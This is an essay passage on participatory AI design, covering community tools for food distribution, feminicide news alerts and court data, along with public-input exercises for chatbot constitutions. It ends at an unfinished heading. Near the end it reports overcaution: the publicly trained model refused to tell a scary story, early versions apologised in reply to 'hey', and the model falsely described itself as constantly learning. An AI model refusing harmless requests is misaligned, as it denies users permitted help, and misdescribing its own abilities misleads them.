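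Organisers can avoid conflict by choosing whom they hear from. In 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, the leaders picked most of the participants. One practitioner described the method as "just talk to some of your friends". Leaders often choose this way for convenience, but the result may be the same as if they had chosen people for their opinions. In Arnstein's day, cities put a few "worthy" poor people on boards. Those who took part in the Model Cities programme tended to be upwardly mobile workers, whose agreement was little evidence of what unemployed people thought. An interviewee at an AI company mocked the company's attitude: "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine."

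All these failures become more harmful when an organisation uses the exercise to defend its decision. In New Haven, officials called 300 residents to a meeting about a Model Cities proposal that the officials had already written. They asked for a show of hands on whether people favoured a health clinic, and told the angry audience that this was participation in planning. Birhane and colleagues give an older and much graver example from British colonial Africa, where the government ruled through local chiefs and so claimed local consent for its own rules.

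In *FAccT-Checked*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) reviewed research on AI in journalism and found that newsrooms mostly adopt vendors' systems from the top down, with little involvement of journalists in the design. Inviting journalists to a workshop would not change this if editors and vendors still made every decision. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a chapter on public space, similarly warns that organisations can accept the suggestions they like while keeping control of the agenda and the product.

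Participation-washing can happen without bad intentions. Officials in Allegheny County may have sincerely believed that service providers spoke for families. A useful check is whether the participants' refusal would have changed anything. If not, their agreement is not evidence of consent.

### Why developers limit participation

Developers have practical reasons for offering people less say than they ask for. Groves and colleagues conducted their interviews in late 2022 and early 2023, when general-purpose chatbots were just beginning to reach the public. Their interviewees generally approved of participation but described it as expensive and hard to justify to managers. One said a company has to pay for it "before you need something from people", and the benefits are hard to measure. Another wanted to do more but thought making language models truthful was more urgent. Often nobody was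 in charge of participation, and those who promoted it weren't rewarded. Many of the interviewees had volunteered because the subject interested them, so their colleagues were probably doing even less.

Time is a related problem, because trust can take years to build, while product teams work to quarterly targets and academics to grants and semesters. One of Delgado's interviewees said that full participation would mean having people in the office for every decision, which would leave them without "a life to live". This exaggerates what participants want, but the concern for their time is reasonable, since a claimant with two jobs may prefer one good meeting to a seat on a board.

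Developers also need to keep some information confidential. Some of it is commercial, and one of Groves's interviewees feared that publishing even the company's methods of participation would give away intellectual property. Other information is kept confidential to protect the public, since a council can't share its case files with a group of claimants. Hossain and Ahmed (2021), in *Towards a New Participatory Approach for Designing Artificial Intelligence and Data-Driven Technologies*, suggest showing participants anonymised data. This would often work, although in a small town a file on a disabled father of five may identify him without his name. Participants could sign confidentiality agreements instead, but then they could not report back to the people they represent.

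Hossain and Ahmed were responding to two Norwegian researchers, Tone Bratteteig and Guri Verne, who had asked whether AI makes participatory design obsolete. Designers cannot fully explain a neural network, a model that learns patterns from examples, because they do not fully understand it themselves. It may also keep learning after people have evaluated it. Hossain and Ahmed replied that much AI uses simpler methods, such as comparing a new case with the most similar old ones. That reply was reasonable in 2021 but is less helpful now that most prominent systems use neural networks.

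People can judge what a system does without knowing how it works inside. For example, claimants can see that the software keeps refusing people with irregular shifts, even if no engineer can say exactly why. Changes to the system are a harder problem. Claimants who approved the software in March have not approved the version that replaces it in June, so a council that took their approval seriously would have to ask again after each major update.

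The most serious difficulty is scale. As Sloane and colleagues explain, an AI company makes money by selling the same product in new places at little extra cost, but each new place has its own people to consult. The developer of a model that anyone can use for almost anything cannot list everyone it affects. One of Groves's interviewees had brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company did not think it had much useful impact. People who test a specific product give clearer answers because they can picture how it will affect them.

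These are good reasons to involve fewer people, meet less often or start with a specific use, but weaker reasons to keep every decision from participants. Once a council has brought twelve claimants together to discuss a scoring rule, letting them veto it requires no extra meeting and no more technical knowledge than asking for their opinion. The difference is that the council might not get the rule it wanted.

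### When consultation is worth having

Arnstein criticised token consultation, but she gives a good example of useful consultation. Planners in Denver believed that poor residents needed lessons in shopping because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The residents could change the plan without being given any power because the planners were willing to accept that they were wrong.

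Consultation has other advantages. A survey can reach people who would never join a board, and the final decision stays with the elected council. Birhane and colleagues likewise think some decisions belong to democratic institutions, which a private firm's participatory exercise cannot replace.

Several of Delgado's interviewees concluded that any participation, even two hours, is better than none. Delgado and colleagues disagree, arguing that a bad exercise can exploit participants, strengthen whoever already dominates their community, or take the place of something better. The "better than nothing" argument holds for the Denver meeting, which changed the plan, but not for the New Haven meeting, which took up residents' evening and only let officials claim their support.

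The timing and terms of a consultation largely determine which of the two it will resemble. A council could ask claimants about the software before signing a contract, tell them that their role is advisory, and pay them for their time. It could then publish which suggestions it rejected and why. The process would still be on Arnstein's fourth rung, but claimants whose suggestions were rejected would have the council's reasons in writing when they appealed a refusal or voted in the next election.

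## AI tools built with community organisations

Written reasons help a claimant argue with the council, but they do not change the software. Delgado and colleagues found that projects rarely let participants influence the model itself, though a few have. Those that have tried include a food charity in Pittsburgh, activists across the Americas who record killings of women, and a group in Argentina that works with a criminal court.

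### Dividing donated food by vote

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described WeBuildAI in 2019, and researchers still cite it as a model for putting AI under shared control. They built it with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers collect surplus food from shops and other donors and drive it to organisations that feed people. The charity had to choose a recipient for each donation. A nearby pantry would save the driver time, but one across the city might serve poorer people or have received nothing for weeks.

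The WeBuildAI researchers asked donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff to choose between pairs of possible recipients. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers to estimate how much that person cared about distance, poverty and other factors. When a donation arrived, each person's model ranked the possible recipients. As *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains, WeBuildAI combined the rankings by *Borda count*, a voting method that gives each option points based on its place in each ranking.

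Suppose three organisations could take a donation, and each group of participants has agreed on one ranking.

| Group | First place (2 points) | Second place (1 point) | Third place (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | A | B | C |
| Volunteers | B | C | A |
| Recipients | B | A | C |

B wins with 5 points, against 3 for A and 1 for C. But the charity might worry about losing its donors and count their ranking four times. A would then get 8 points from the donors and 1 from the recipients. B would get 4 from the donors and 2 from each of the other groups. A would win by 9 to 8, although no group had changed its ranking. If the donors counted three times, A and B would tie at 7.

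The list of options can matter too. If the donors' ranking counts five times and the others count twice each, B wins by 13 to 12. Suppose C is closed that day and the charity takes it off the list. First place is now worth one point and second place nothing, so A wins by 5 to 4. C had no chance of getting the food, but the volunteers had ranked it between B and A, which gave B a larger lead. Whoever sets the weights or draws up the list can therefore decide a close vote, even if they don't vote themselves.

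Lee and colleagues asked the participants how much each group should count, and the participants gave the most weight to the charity's staff. This may have been sensible, since the staff saw the whole operation, but it left much of the power with the organisation when participants had the chance to take it away.

The researchers reported that the system would have distributed food more fairly than the charity had. They tested this on records of past donations, so the finding concerns where food would have gone, not whether anyone ate better. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the project for a different finding, that participants who understand how and why a system uses data are more inclined to trust it. Such trust is valuable, though people can also trust a system that treats them badly.

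*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* suggests using similar votes to govern AI systems that many contributors assemble from separate models. The researchers built and ran their own test systems centrally, and say they did not put collective governance into practice. They also mention that votes could depend on how much each contributor adds. In Pittsburgh, such a rule could have given the most votes to the donors, who supply the food, and the fewest to the people who need it.

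### Finding news reports of feminicide

*Feminicide* is the gender-related killing of women. Feminists in Latin America adopted the term partly to stress the state's responsibility when it neglects or tolerates such killings. Eighteen countries have made feminicide a crime, but official figures are often incomplete or hard to obtain. Activists have responded by compiling their own databases, mostly from news reports. They search for the reports and copy the details into spreadsheets one at a time, and many of the articles they have to read are about other violent deaths.

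Data Against Feminicide, a project that began in 2019 and 2020, set out to make it easier for activists to record feminicides. One of its leaders, Helena Suárez Val, has monitored feminicides in Uruguay for over ten years, and the others are researchers. The team first considered a system that would automatically find cases, verify them and enter them in a database. The activists objected. Catherine D'Ignazio recalls in MIT News' *3 Questions* that they saw themselves as witnesses and considered the emotional burden of reading about each death central to their work. Dawn Wilcox, a school nurse in Texas who runs the database Women Count USA, spends many hours looking for photographs of the victims.

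The activists also had a practical reason to keep control. Laws and activist groups define feminicide in different ways, so no single program could decide which deaths to count. The team gave up full automation and left the final decision on every case to the activists. Engineers who had not consulted anyone might well have built a fully automated version, believing it would help.

The team built two tools instead. One is a browser extension that highlights names, places and dates in an article. The other sends email alerts, and Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, in *News as Data for Activists*, describe how it works:

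1. Each group chooses its keywords, region and news sources.
2. Every day, the system searches services that together cover tens of thousands of news sites.
3. A model estimates the probability that each article is relevant to the group, and the system discards articles that score below a threshold, normally 0.75.
4. The system puts articles about the same killing together, because activists had found it exhausting to read about one death again and again.
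5. The group receives the list by email and decides which cases to record.

For Women Count USA, the search matched about 15,000 articles a day in the largest news service, and the model passed 0.94 per cent of them, or about 140. For MuMaLá, a group in Argentina, the model passed 9 per cent of about 800 articles, or about 70.

The models behind these figures were small. The team trained one on 399 English articles and another on 424 Spanish ones, which it had collected and labelled with Women Count USA and Feminicidio Uruguay. Both used logistic regression, a simple statistical method that turns features of a text into a probability. On articles not used in training, the English model was right 84.8 per cent of the time and the Spanish model 81.6 per cent. *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* (Dogan, 2022) also reports a test on 74 articles in which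 the model found 93 per cent of the relevant ones.

### Groups that the first model failed

In spring 2021, seven groups in the United States, Argentina and Uruguay tried the tools for eight weeks. Every week the team asked them how much they agreed that the tools had made it easier or less taxing to find and record cases, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| What the group tracked | Average answer |
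|---|---|
| Missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls | 2.55 |
| Black women killed by police | 2.75 |
| Feminicides of Black women | 2.83 |
| All feminicides in a country or region (four groups) | 3.86 |

Wilcox wrote that she had found 38 cases in one week, some from sources she had never seen. An activist at the Sovereign Bodies Institute, which tracks missing and murdered Indigenous people, wrote that most articles were irrelevant and added, "I'm actually spending more time than usual". These averages come from very few people, but the same division appeared in the focus groups. An accuracy figure of about 85 per cent did not show it, much as overall error rates had not shown the failures of face-analysis software on darker-skinned women.

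Dogan suggests several causes. Too few of the training articles may have been about Black and Indigenous women, and journalists write about these victims differently or not at all. Bhargava and colleagues add that articles often leave out a victim's race or Indigenous identity. Some Indigenous and Black news outlets publish only as PDF files or on Facebook, which the system could not search. Better training could solve only the first of these problems.

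Although activists had taken part from the beginning, the model still failed three of the seven groups. Dogan concludes that participatory methods cannot fully prevent such failures. Here, though, they helped the team discover the failure within weeks, because the team was asking each group separately. Two of the dissatisfied groups also agreed to keep working with the team, which they might not have done with a company that had sent them a survey.

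*Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes the two new models that followed, one for the Sovereign Bodies Institute and one for the African American Policy Forum, which tracks police violence against Black women. The team first trained each model on cases from the group's own database, so that the group determined what counted as relevant. The results were still poor. The Policy Forum's model returned many articles about police killings of Black men, which newspapers cover far more often. Its training data included plenty of examples of police violence but few near misses from which it could learn that the victim's gender mattered.

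So the team collected near misses, such as police killings of men and murders that the police were merely investigating. It also gave every article two labels, one for police violence and one for feminicide, instead of a single label for the combination. Harini Suresh's doctoral thesis, Suresh (2023), in *Context and Participation in Machine Learning*, compares three ways of using the labels. The best one relied on a basic rule of probability:

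P(police violence and feminicide) = P(police violence) × P(feminicide, given police violence)

One model estimates the first probability on the right. Another, trained only on articles about police violence, estimates the second. In an example with invented numbers, an article about an officer who killed a woman might score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and pass the threshold of 0.75. If the victim was a man, the score might be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An article about a husband who killed his wife before police arrived might score 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The system would send the activists only the first article.

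The new models did extremely well in the laboratory and much less well on the daily news.

| | African American Policy Forum | Sovereign Bodies Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in the dataset | 742 | 679 |
| Relevant articles among the 100 ranked highest, in testing | 99% | 97% |
| Relevant articles among those returned in December 2021 | 12 of 37 | 10 of 20 |

About a third of the articles in each dataset were relevant, but relevant articles make up a tiny share of the news. Suppose five relevant articles appear among 1,000 irrelevant ones. A model that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the irrelevant articles will produce ten false alarms, so at most a third of the articles it flags can be relevant.

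The December figures are still a considerable improvement, since the first model found almost nothing relevant for these two groups. Most of the gain may have come from the new examples, because when the researchers trained a single ordinary model on the same articles, it scored 97 and 96 per cent in the laboratory test, only slightly below the more elaborate method.

After the December trial, the team added 30 of the false alarms to the Policy Forum's training data. Some were about the trial of Kim Potter, a female police officer who had killed a Black man, Daunte Wright. The model's main laboratory score fell by 6 per cent because the dataset was now harder, but the model produced fewer new false alarms on the live news. A team that looked only at the laboratory score might have rejected the better model.

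In these tests, members of the research team judged the articles themselves, for only two or three weeks, and the figures do not measure how many cases the system missed. A longer trial by the activists was still under way when Suresh wrote the thesis. The team also decided not to label the victims' race, because articles often do not mention it and guessing it from names or photographs is ethically dubious. The Policy Forum's model therefore looks for women killed by police, and the activists have to work out which of them were Black. A model trained on articles that misgender trans victims may also learn to misgender them.

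The best evidence of practical benefit comes from the activists. Mujeres de Negro Rosario, a group in Argentina, told the developers that the tool saved time and spared its members some of the emotional burden. Several groups said they regularly found new cases with it. The developers themselves reported this testimony, but the activists were well placed to know whether a case was new to them. The number of alerts cannot show whether more complete databases have changed how police or governments act.

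The activist groups had decided what the tool should do, but they also depended on the universities to keep it running. In late 2021 and early 2022, the alerts delivered nothing for more than three months because the news service that supplied most of the system's articles had serious technical problems. Many people stopped using the alerts.

Bhargava and colleagues nonetheless counted 26 groups with almost 100 separate searches. According to Ars Electronica's *Honorary Mention*, an award notice that includes the project's own summary, the team has since worked with five Brazilian human rights organisations and begun designing a Swahili model with Femicide Count Kenya. Northeastern University, one of the project's partners, says groups use the same technology to find reports of mass shootings, anti-trans violence and prosecutions of pregnant women.

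### Agreeing on labels

People who read about feminicide every day also notice that some articles blame the victim or treat her death as a crime of passion. The Data Against Feminicide team wondered whether software could point out such passages to journalists, or help activists hold newspapers to account. Any such tool would need labelled examples, and somebody would have to decide what counted as harmful reporting.

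Data workers usually label data alone, using categories a client gives them. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which participants could change the categories, bring their own articles and discuss whether anyone should build an AI tool at all. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries, most of them activists, journalists or researchers, took part in online workshops and did further labelling from home.

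The researchers drafted a first list of good and bad practices in English, based on published guidelines for journalists, and translated it into Spanish and Portuguese. Fifty people tried it at the first workshop, and a translation problem came up immediately. The English list gave "passionate outburst" as a mild example of sensational language, but the Spanish version used *crimen pasional*, a much more serious phrase long used to excuse men who kill women.

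Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a killing, because countries document crimes differently. Published guidelines also conflict, including on whether to name victims. Some news organisations name them to honour their memory, while Korean media usually withhold names to protect families' privacy. Among Apache people, naming the dead is taboo. If these questions had been put to a majority vote, the results would have depended on who attended, and 60 per cent of the people at the first workshop spoke Spanish.

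The team held separate workshops in Spanish (31 people) and English (14 people). Participants worked in groups of three to five, mostly with others from the same country or region.

One group discussed a Cuban article about a 17-year-old mother from a *batey*, a poor rural settlement, whose former husband had reportedly struck her with "several machete blows". A participant had labelled the phrase sensationalism. Another, from Puerto Rico, pointed out that almost all recorded feminicides there in 2023 and 2024 involved guns, and that reporters mention a weapon more readily when people associate it with the poor. The first participant then recalled how respectfully the Chilean press had covered killings in upper-class families, and concluded that mentioning the machete also marked the whole settlement as violent. The discussion led to a broader definition of "othering", the label for language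 that presents people as alien or inferior.

A group discussing Mexico noticed that one article described a victim as an escort and gradually disparaged her character, while its description of her killer changed from "client" to "banker". They wanted labels for how reporters portray perpetrators, because the draft labels were mostly about victims. In the European group, one researcher found an article's long description of a murder too graphic, but its details had helped her recognise a pattern of controlling behaviour. The group decided that sensational wording and excessive detail were different faults and needed different labels. Participants at the first workshop had already persuaded the team to label photographs and to add a category for passive sentences that excuse the killer.

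Gao and colleagues call the aim of these discussions *tactical consensus*, a practical agreement that people negotiate for a particular purpose and context. Software needs consistent labels, so participants agree on labels that are good enough to use, without claiming they are right everywhere. This worked fairly well in Spanish, because most participants came from Latin America and shared a lot of history. It was harder in English, which people from countries including Nepal and Kenya were using as a second language. An Egyptian participant warned that English-language reports in the region tend to be more progressive than Arabic ones, so an English dataset would misrepresent local journalism.

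Tactical consensus is a useful idea, but these workshops were an easy test of it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the participants' shared feminist commitments made agreement easier. A newspaper editor might defend details that the activists had labelled as harmful, and a victim's relatives might want her name published in a country where reporters usually leave it out. A dataset could preserve such disagreements by recording each person's label and reasons. The team is experimenting with ways to do this, and two participants offered to study where people had disagreed.

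### Paying participants

The first workshop was unpaid, partly because 113 people had registered and the universities had no easy way to pay them. Participants in the later workshops received $60, or $100 if they led a group. Afterwards, 28 people labelled articles from home for $40 each, plus another $50 to $150 if they labelled five or more.

This pay was generous for someone who labelled one article but less so for the most productive participants. Someone who labelled 60 articles could earn at most $190, or about $3.20 for each account of a violent death. The team chose not to pay strictly by the article because it did not want to reward only speed and volume. It held weekly video calls where participants could discuss difficult articles or just talk, and it encouraged them to take breaks.

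The researchers considered asking participants how to divide the money but decided against it, reasoning that budgets and international payment rules left participants little real influence and that consulting them would be a burden. This explanation is honest, and pretending to consult them would have been worse. But the organisers had told people they would be paid without saying how much. In a project about the value of data workers' labour, they could have published the budget and let participants choose between two or three affordable payment schemes. Some payments also arrived late, and researchers had to advance money themselves.

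Most feedback on the payments was positive, though Gao and colleagues recognise that some people may have kept complaints to themselves. In a survey, participants gave an average score of 4.6 out of 5 when asked whether they had learned something relevant to their work.

No tool has come out of the workshops so far. Some participants worried that AI would make news stories more alike or introduce false information. One hoped that producing the data would teach people to read the news so critically that "the AI system itself may ultimately be unnecessary". The workshops provide good evidence about process, since the labels changed when participants objected to them. To find out whether these labels produce a better model, researchers would have to compare them with labels from ordinary data workers. They would need to test separately whether the model improves journalism. Gao and colleagues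 estimate that this approach may take months to do work that a company could outsource and finish in a week.

### AymurAI and the Buenos Aires court

News reports of feminicide appear after a woman has died. Courts often deal with violence earlier, for example when a man threatens his partner, but in Latin America they publish little information about such cases. DataGénero, an Argentine organisation that monitors gender data, began working on this problem in March 2022 and developed AymurAI, a program that helps court officials turn written rulings into public data.

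A court ruling may be many pages long, and the details of the violence and the relationship between the people involved could be anywhere in it. AymurAI looks for these details and suggests entries for a table. An official checks the entries and, as with the news alerts, makes the final decision. The court can then publish the results without names. Feminist groups, researchers and policymakers could use them to see what kinds of violence the court deals with and how it responds.

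The program runs on the court's own computers, so officials do not have to send victims' files to an outside company. Running it locally also protects the court from the kind of failure that interrupted the news alerts, but someone still has to fix the program when it breaks.

Yasmín Quiroga, a member of the team, is a lawyer, data analyst and secretary of Criminal Court 10 in Buenos Aires. She knew what the rulings meant, how her colleagues worked and what they might find tedious. Suchman's researchers had no such position at the law firm. Having a colleague inside the court is an advantage, but such a project may be hard to extend to courts where the team knows nobody. DataGénero's other partners included software cooperatives and Collective.ai, a group of machine learning developers.

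The team later wrote about its experience in a paper that won a Best Paper award at the CHI conference in 2025. According to the abstract on the AymurAI project's website, the team wanted to show the feminist labour behind the software, which descriptions of a finished product usually leave out. Because the team is reflecting on its own work, the paper is a good source for what that work involved and how it felt, but a poor one for how often the program misreads a ruling. The award isn't evidence of the program's accuracy either, because it recognised the team's approach to AI.

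The original plan was to work with criminal courts in Argentina and Mexico. AymurAI went into use as a prototype in Quiroga's court, which is an achievement for a small organisation but little evidence of how well the tool would work elsewhere. Judges in another city may write their rulings differently, and another court may not want outsiders to count its decisions.

Court officials use the program, but the affected community is the women whose cases appear in the rulings. These women's interests mostly coincide with DataGénero's, since public data could expose courts that take violence lightly. But a victim may still be identifiable after her name is removed, so she has good reason to want a say in which details the court publishes. Neither a court secretary nor a feminist organisation can automatically consent for her.

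### From paper to pilot

AymurAI received support from the Feminist AI Research Network, which the A+ Alliance set up to help feminists in Latin America, the Middle East and Asia develop their own AI projects. The network takes projects from a paper that sets out a problem and a possible solution to a prototype, and then to a pilot with potential users. AymurAI's publications follow this path, with the first describing a plan and the later one describing an existing tool.

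Working in stages lets a team discover that an idea is bad before anyone has paid for the software, but only if the funder is prepared to stop and a paper that concludes "do not build this" counts as a success. A project that reaches the pilot stage has satisfied its supporters, but this does not by itself show that it has helped anyone.

Two other projects from the network illustrate what a result would look like. SafeHER, from the Philippines, concerns women's safety on public transport, so its value would depend on whether women travel more safely or feel able to make journeys they used to avoid, rather than on the number of downloads. E.D.I.A., from the Argentine foundation Vía Libre, lets people who cannot program test language models for stereotypes. For example, a nurse could compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ only in whether the nurse described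 is a man or a woman, without having to build a model or persuade a company to give her access to its offices. But finding a stereotype does not oblige the company to remove it, so the tool's success would partly depend on how developers respond.

Most published accounts of these projects come from the people who built or funded them, while outsiders have mainly given them recognition. Ars Electronica's jury praised Data Against Feminicide for its care and urgency. Yuce (2026), reviewing D'Ignazio's book about the project, describes a slow design process that rested on trust between researchers and activists. Both opinions are independent, but neither the jury nor the reviewer tested the software. The developers of the email alerts deserve credit for publishing unfavourable figures about their own system, and those figures are more informative than the praise.

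An outside evaluation need not be expensive. For AymurAI, two officials could enter the details of the same 100 rulings, one by hand and the other with the program's suggestions, and the evaluator could compare their speed and mistakes. A year later, the evaluator could ask journalists, campaigners and women who had been through the court whether they had used the published data, and for what.

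## Public input into general-purpose AI models

DataGénero knew which court would use AymurAI and could talk to the officials there, but a company that develops a general-purpose model cannot list all the people the model affects.

This also changes what organisers can usefully ask. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a high-school teacher asked whether it matters more that a model is respectful or that it conveys clear intentions. The teacher could say far more about what might go wrong if the school gave pupils a tutoring program.

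Suresh and colleagues reviewed the main ways outsiders had influenced general-purpose AI models. Paid workers compare pairs of answers, members of the public vote on rules, and specialists try to make a model misbehave, which is known as *red teaming*. Most of these methods did little more than consult people, a limit that Suresh and colleagues call the *participatory ceiling*. One cause is that companies control the models and have little incentive to share that control. They are seldom liable for what customers do, and a community advisory board might criticise them in public. Public ownership would remove this cause but not the other, which is that a model meant for everyone cannot follow the local knowledge of any one community.

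### A layer between the model and its uses

Suresh and colleagues propose adding a layer between the general model and the products built on it. They take their terms from carpentry, where a subfloor gives the visible floor a level base.

| Layer | What it contains | Who might govern it | Housing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The general-purpose model | Its developer | The model that several software vendors adapt |
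| Subfloor | Shared data, adapted models, tests and rules for one field | Charities, unions, local governments or advocacy groups | A set of test cases, including people with irregular shifts, for any council to use |
| Surface | One product in one place | The people it affects and the organisation using it | One council's software, which claimants may reject |

The subfloor narrows the discussion to one field, so it is clearer whom to invite and which harms to look for. It also saves work, because claimants in one town would not have to rediscover a fault that claimants elsewhere had already documented.

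Suresh and colleagues worked through three hypothetical cases with advice from an expert in each field. In medicine, patient groups could pool recordings of their own dialects and accents, use them to adapt a shared transcription model, and audit it for dangers they know about, such as those Black women face in maternity care. Each clinic and its patients would then decide whether to allow the software in the examination room. In journalism, a union could assemble its members' articles into a licensed dataset and bargain with developers over payment. In finance, cardholders could report declined payments to working groups, which would look for patterns of discrimination that banks do not want to publish.

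The journalism case is the most convincing because writers own something that developers want. Patients and cardholders have less to bargain with. The proposal does not oblige developers to fix the faults these groups find, and the groups may have to repeat their tests if a developer replaces the model. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear who would be responsible when all three layers contributed to a harm. They add that a subfloor with a very wide remit, such as the whole English language, could become another central authority.

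*The urban right to AI* describes a two-year project in Montréal in which 30 community organisations helped to define what makes a public space inclusive. Participants then compared 37,710 pairs of images, and the researchers used their choices to adapt Stable Diffusion XL, a general image generator. At a later workshop, residents made 2,100 judgements. They preferred the adapted model in 700 and the original in 300, and were neutral in the other 1,100. The adaptation helped where people had a preference, but they had none in more than half of the judgements, which a forced choice would have hidden.

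### A public constitution for a chatbot

Other projects involve the public in shaping general-purpose models themselves. The best documented is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. It adapts *Constitutional AI*, an Anthropic training method in which a model produces two answers to a prompt and a second model judges which better fits a written principle. Training then rewards the first model for giving the kind of answer that wins. Anthropic's employees had written the list of principles, or constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested what would happen if members of the public wrote it instead.

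Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, aiming for a representative mix of age, gender, income and region. They could not include race because the company's tools did not track it. They also accepted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trial runs without this filter had produced a lot of nonsense. They thought the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT have never discussed it with friends or family, so the filter probably excluded more people than that figure suggests.

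Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote at least 30 times before they could propose a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but they did not discuss the statements with one another.

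The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275. Some of these decisions were debatable. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's October 2023 account of the project, mentions a rejected proposal to bar people with criminal records from using AI. Removing it may have protected those people, but it also meant that the organisers decided the matter instead of the voters.

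To find agreement, Polis grouped participants who tended to vote alike. It found two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The organisers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' estimated rates of agreement:

group-aware consensus = P(agree, given group A) × P(agree, given group B)

Suppose 95 per cent of the larger group and 30 per cent of the smaller one support a statement. It would win an ordinary vote with about 72 per cent, but its consensus score is only 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.29. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 per cent of each. The organisers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, so the cut-off did not come from any theory of democracy.

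They then merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced 75 principles, about half of which overlapped in content with Anthropic's 58. The public constitution emphasized objectivity and access for disabled people more than Anthropic's did. Some of its principles were too vague to be much help, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities".

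Anthropic trained one small model on the public constitution and another on its standard one, keeping everything else the same. The training initially overemphasized harmlessness, and the team had to rebalance it because early versions answered "hey" with an apology. Anthropic doubted that its team could have succeeded without close help from the method's inventors, which suggests that community groups would struggle to do the same without such help.

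### What changed in the model

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings are Elo scores based on people's comparisons of the models' answers. Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant, and it barely passed the threshold. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point lead means raters would prefer the standard model about 53 times in 100.

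The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. Anthropic called the difference clear but small. The model's answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

Individual answers show the constitution's effects in more detail. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was not, while the standard model answered that it had no view. But the public model also refused to tell a scary story, apparently because one principle favoured the response that is "least scary". The person who proposed that principle may have had menacing robots in mind rather than ghost stories. Another principle favoured answers that indicate learning from mistakes, and the public model described itself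 as constantly learning and improving, whereas the standard model correctly answered that it could not learn from new experiences.

These examples suggest that the public's words influenced the model, sometimes in ways the public may not have wanted. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow each principle. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that the public set the objectives and experts write the detailed rules. This might have avoided the problem with the ghost stories, but participants would then need a way to check the experts' work.

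Participants read in the voting page's instructions that their rules would "directly instruct" a chatbot and that they would play a part in decisions at a leading AI company. But Anthropic used the rules to train a research model and had not committed to using them in its products. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. This was a real change to a widely used product, but a small one given that the exercise produced 75 principles.

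Anthropic's employees still write the main document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models as authors and thanks external reviewers. *Positive Alignment* (2026) puts the constitution's length at about eighty pages and describes its approach as reasoning about ethics rather than prohibiting particular actions. Such a document would be difficult to assemble from one-sentence statements that people vote on separately. This may be a good reason for a small group to write it, but a company could still ask the public to approve or amend the draft.

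### OpenAI's collective alignment

To find out where the public disagreed with its Model Spec, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

OpenAI's researchers chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and produced four answers to each. Participants each ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and gave their reasons. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The two sets of rankings differed most often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

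The 80 per cent figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it may seem. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which may partly explain its agreement with participants. An average also cannot show whether the disagreement was spread evenly across participants or concentrated in a few groups.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns and tested possible amendments. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But the automated method could handle far more participants.

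OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some for the next version of the Model Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were not feasible. Rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy were the least likely to change. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

Some expert review was reasonable because a participant who judges one persuasive political message may see no harm in it, while the company has to consider what happens if a customer sends tailored versions to millions of voters. But OpenAI could have explained this to the participants and asked them again. Some might have changed their minds, and any remaining objections would have been much better informed.

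### STELA: asking underrepresented groups

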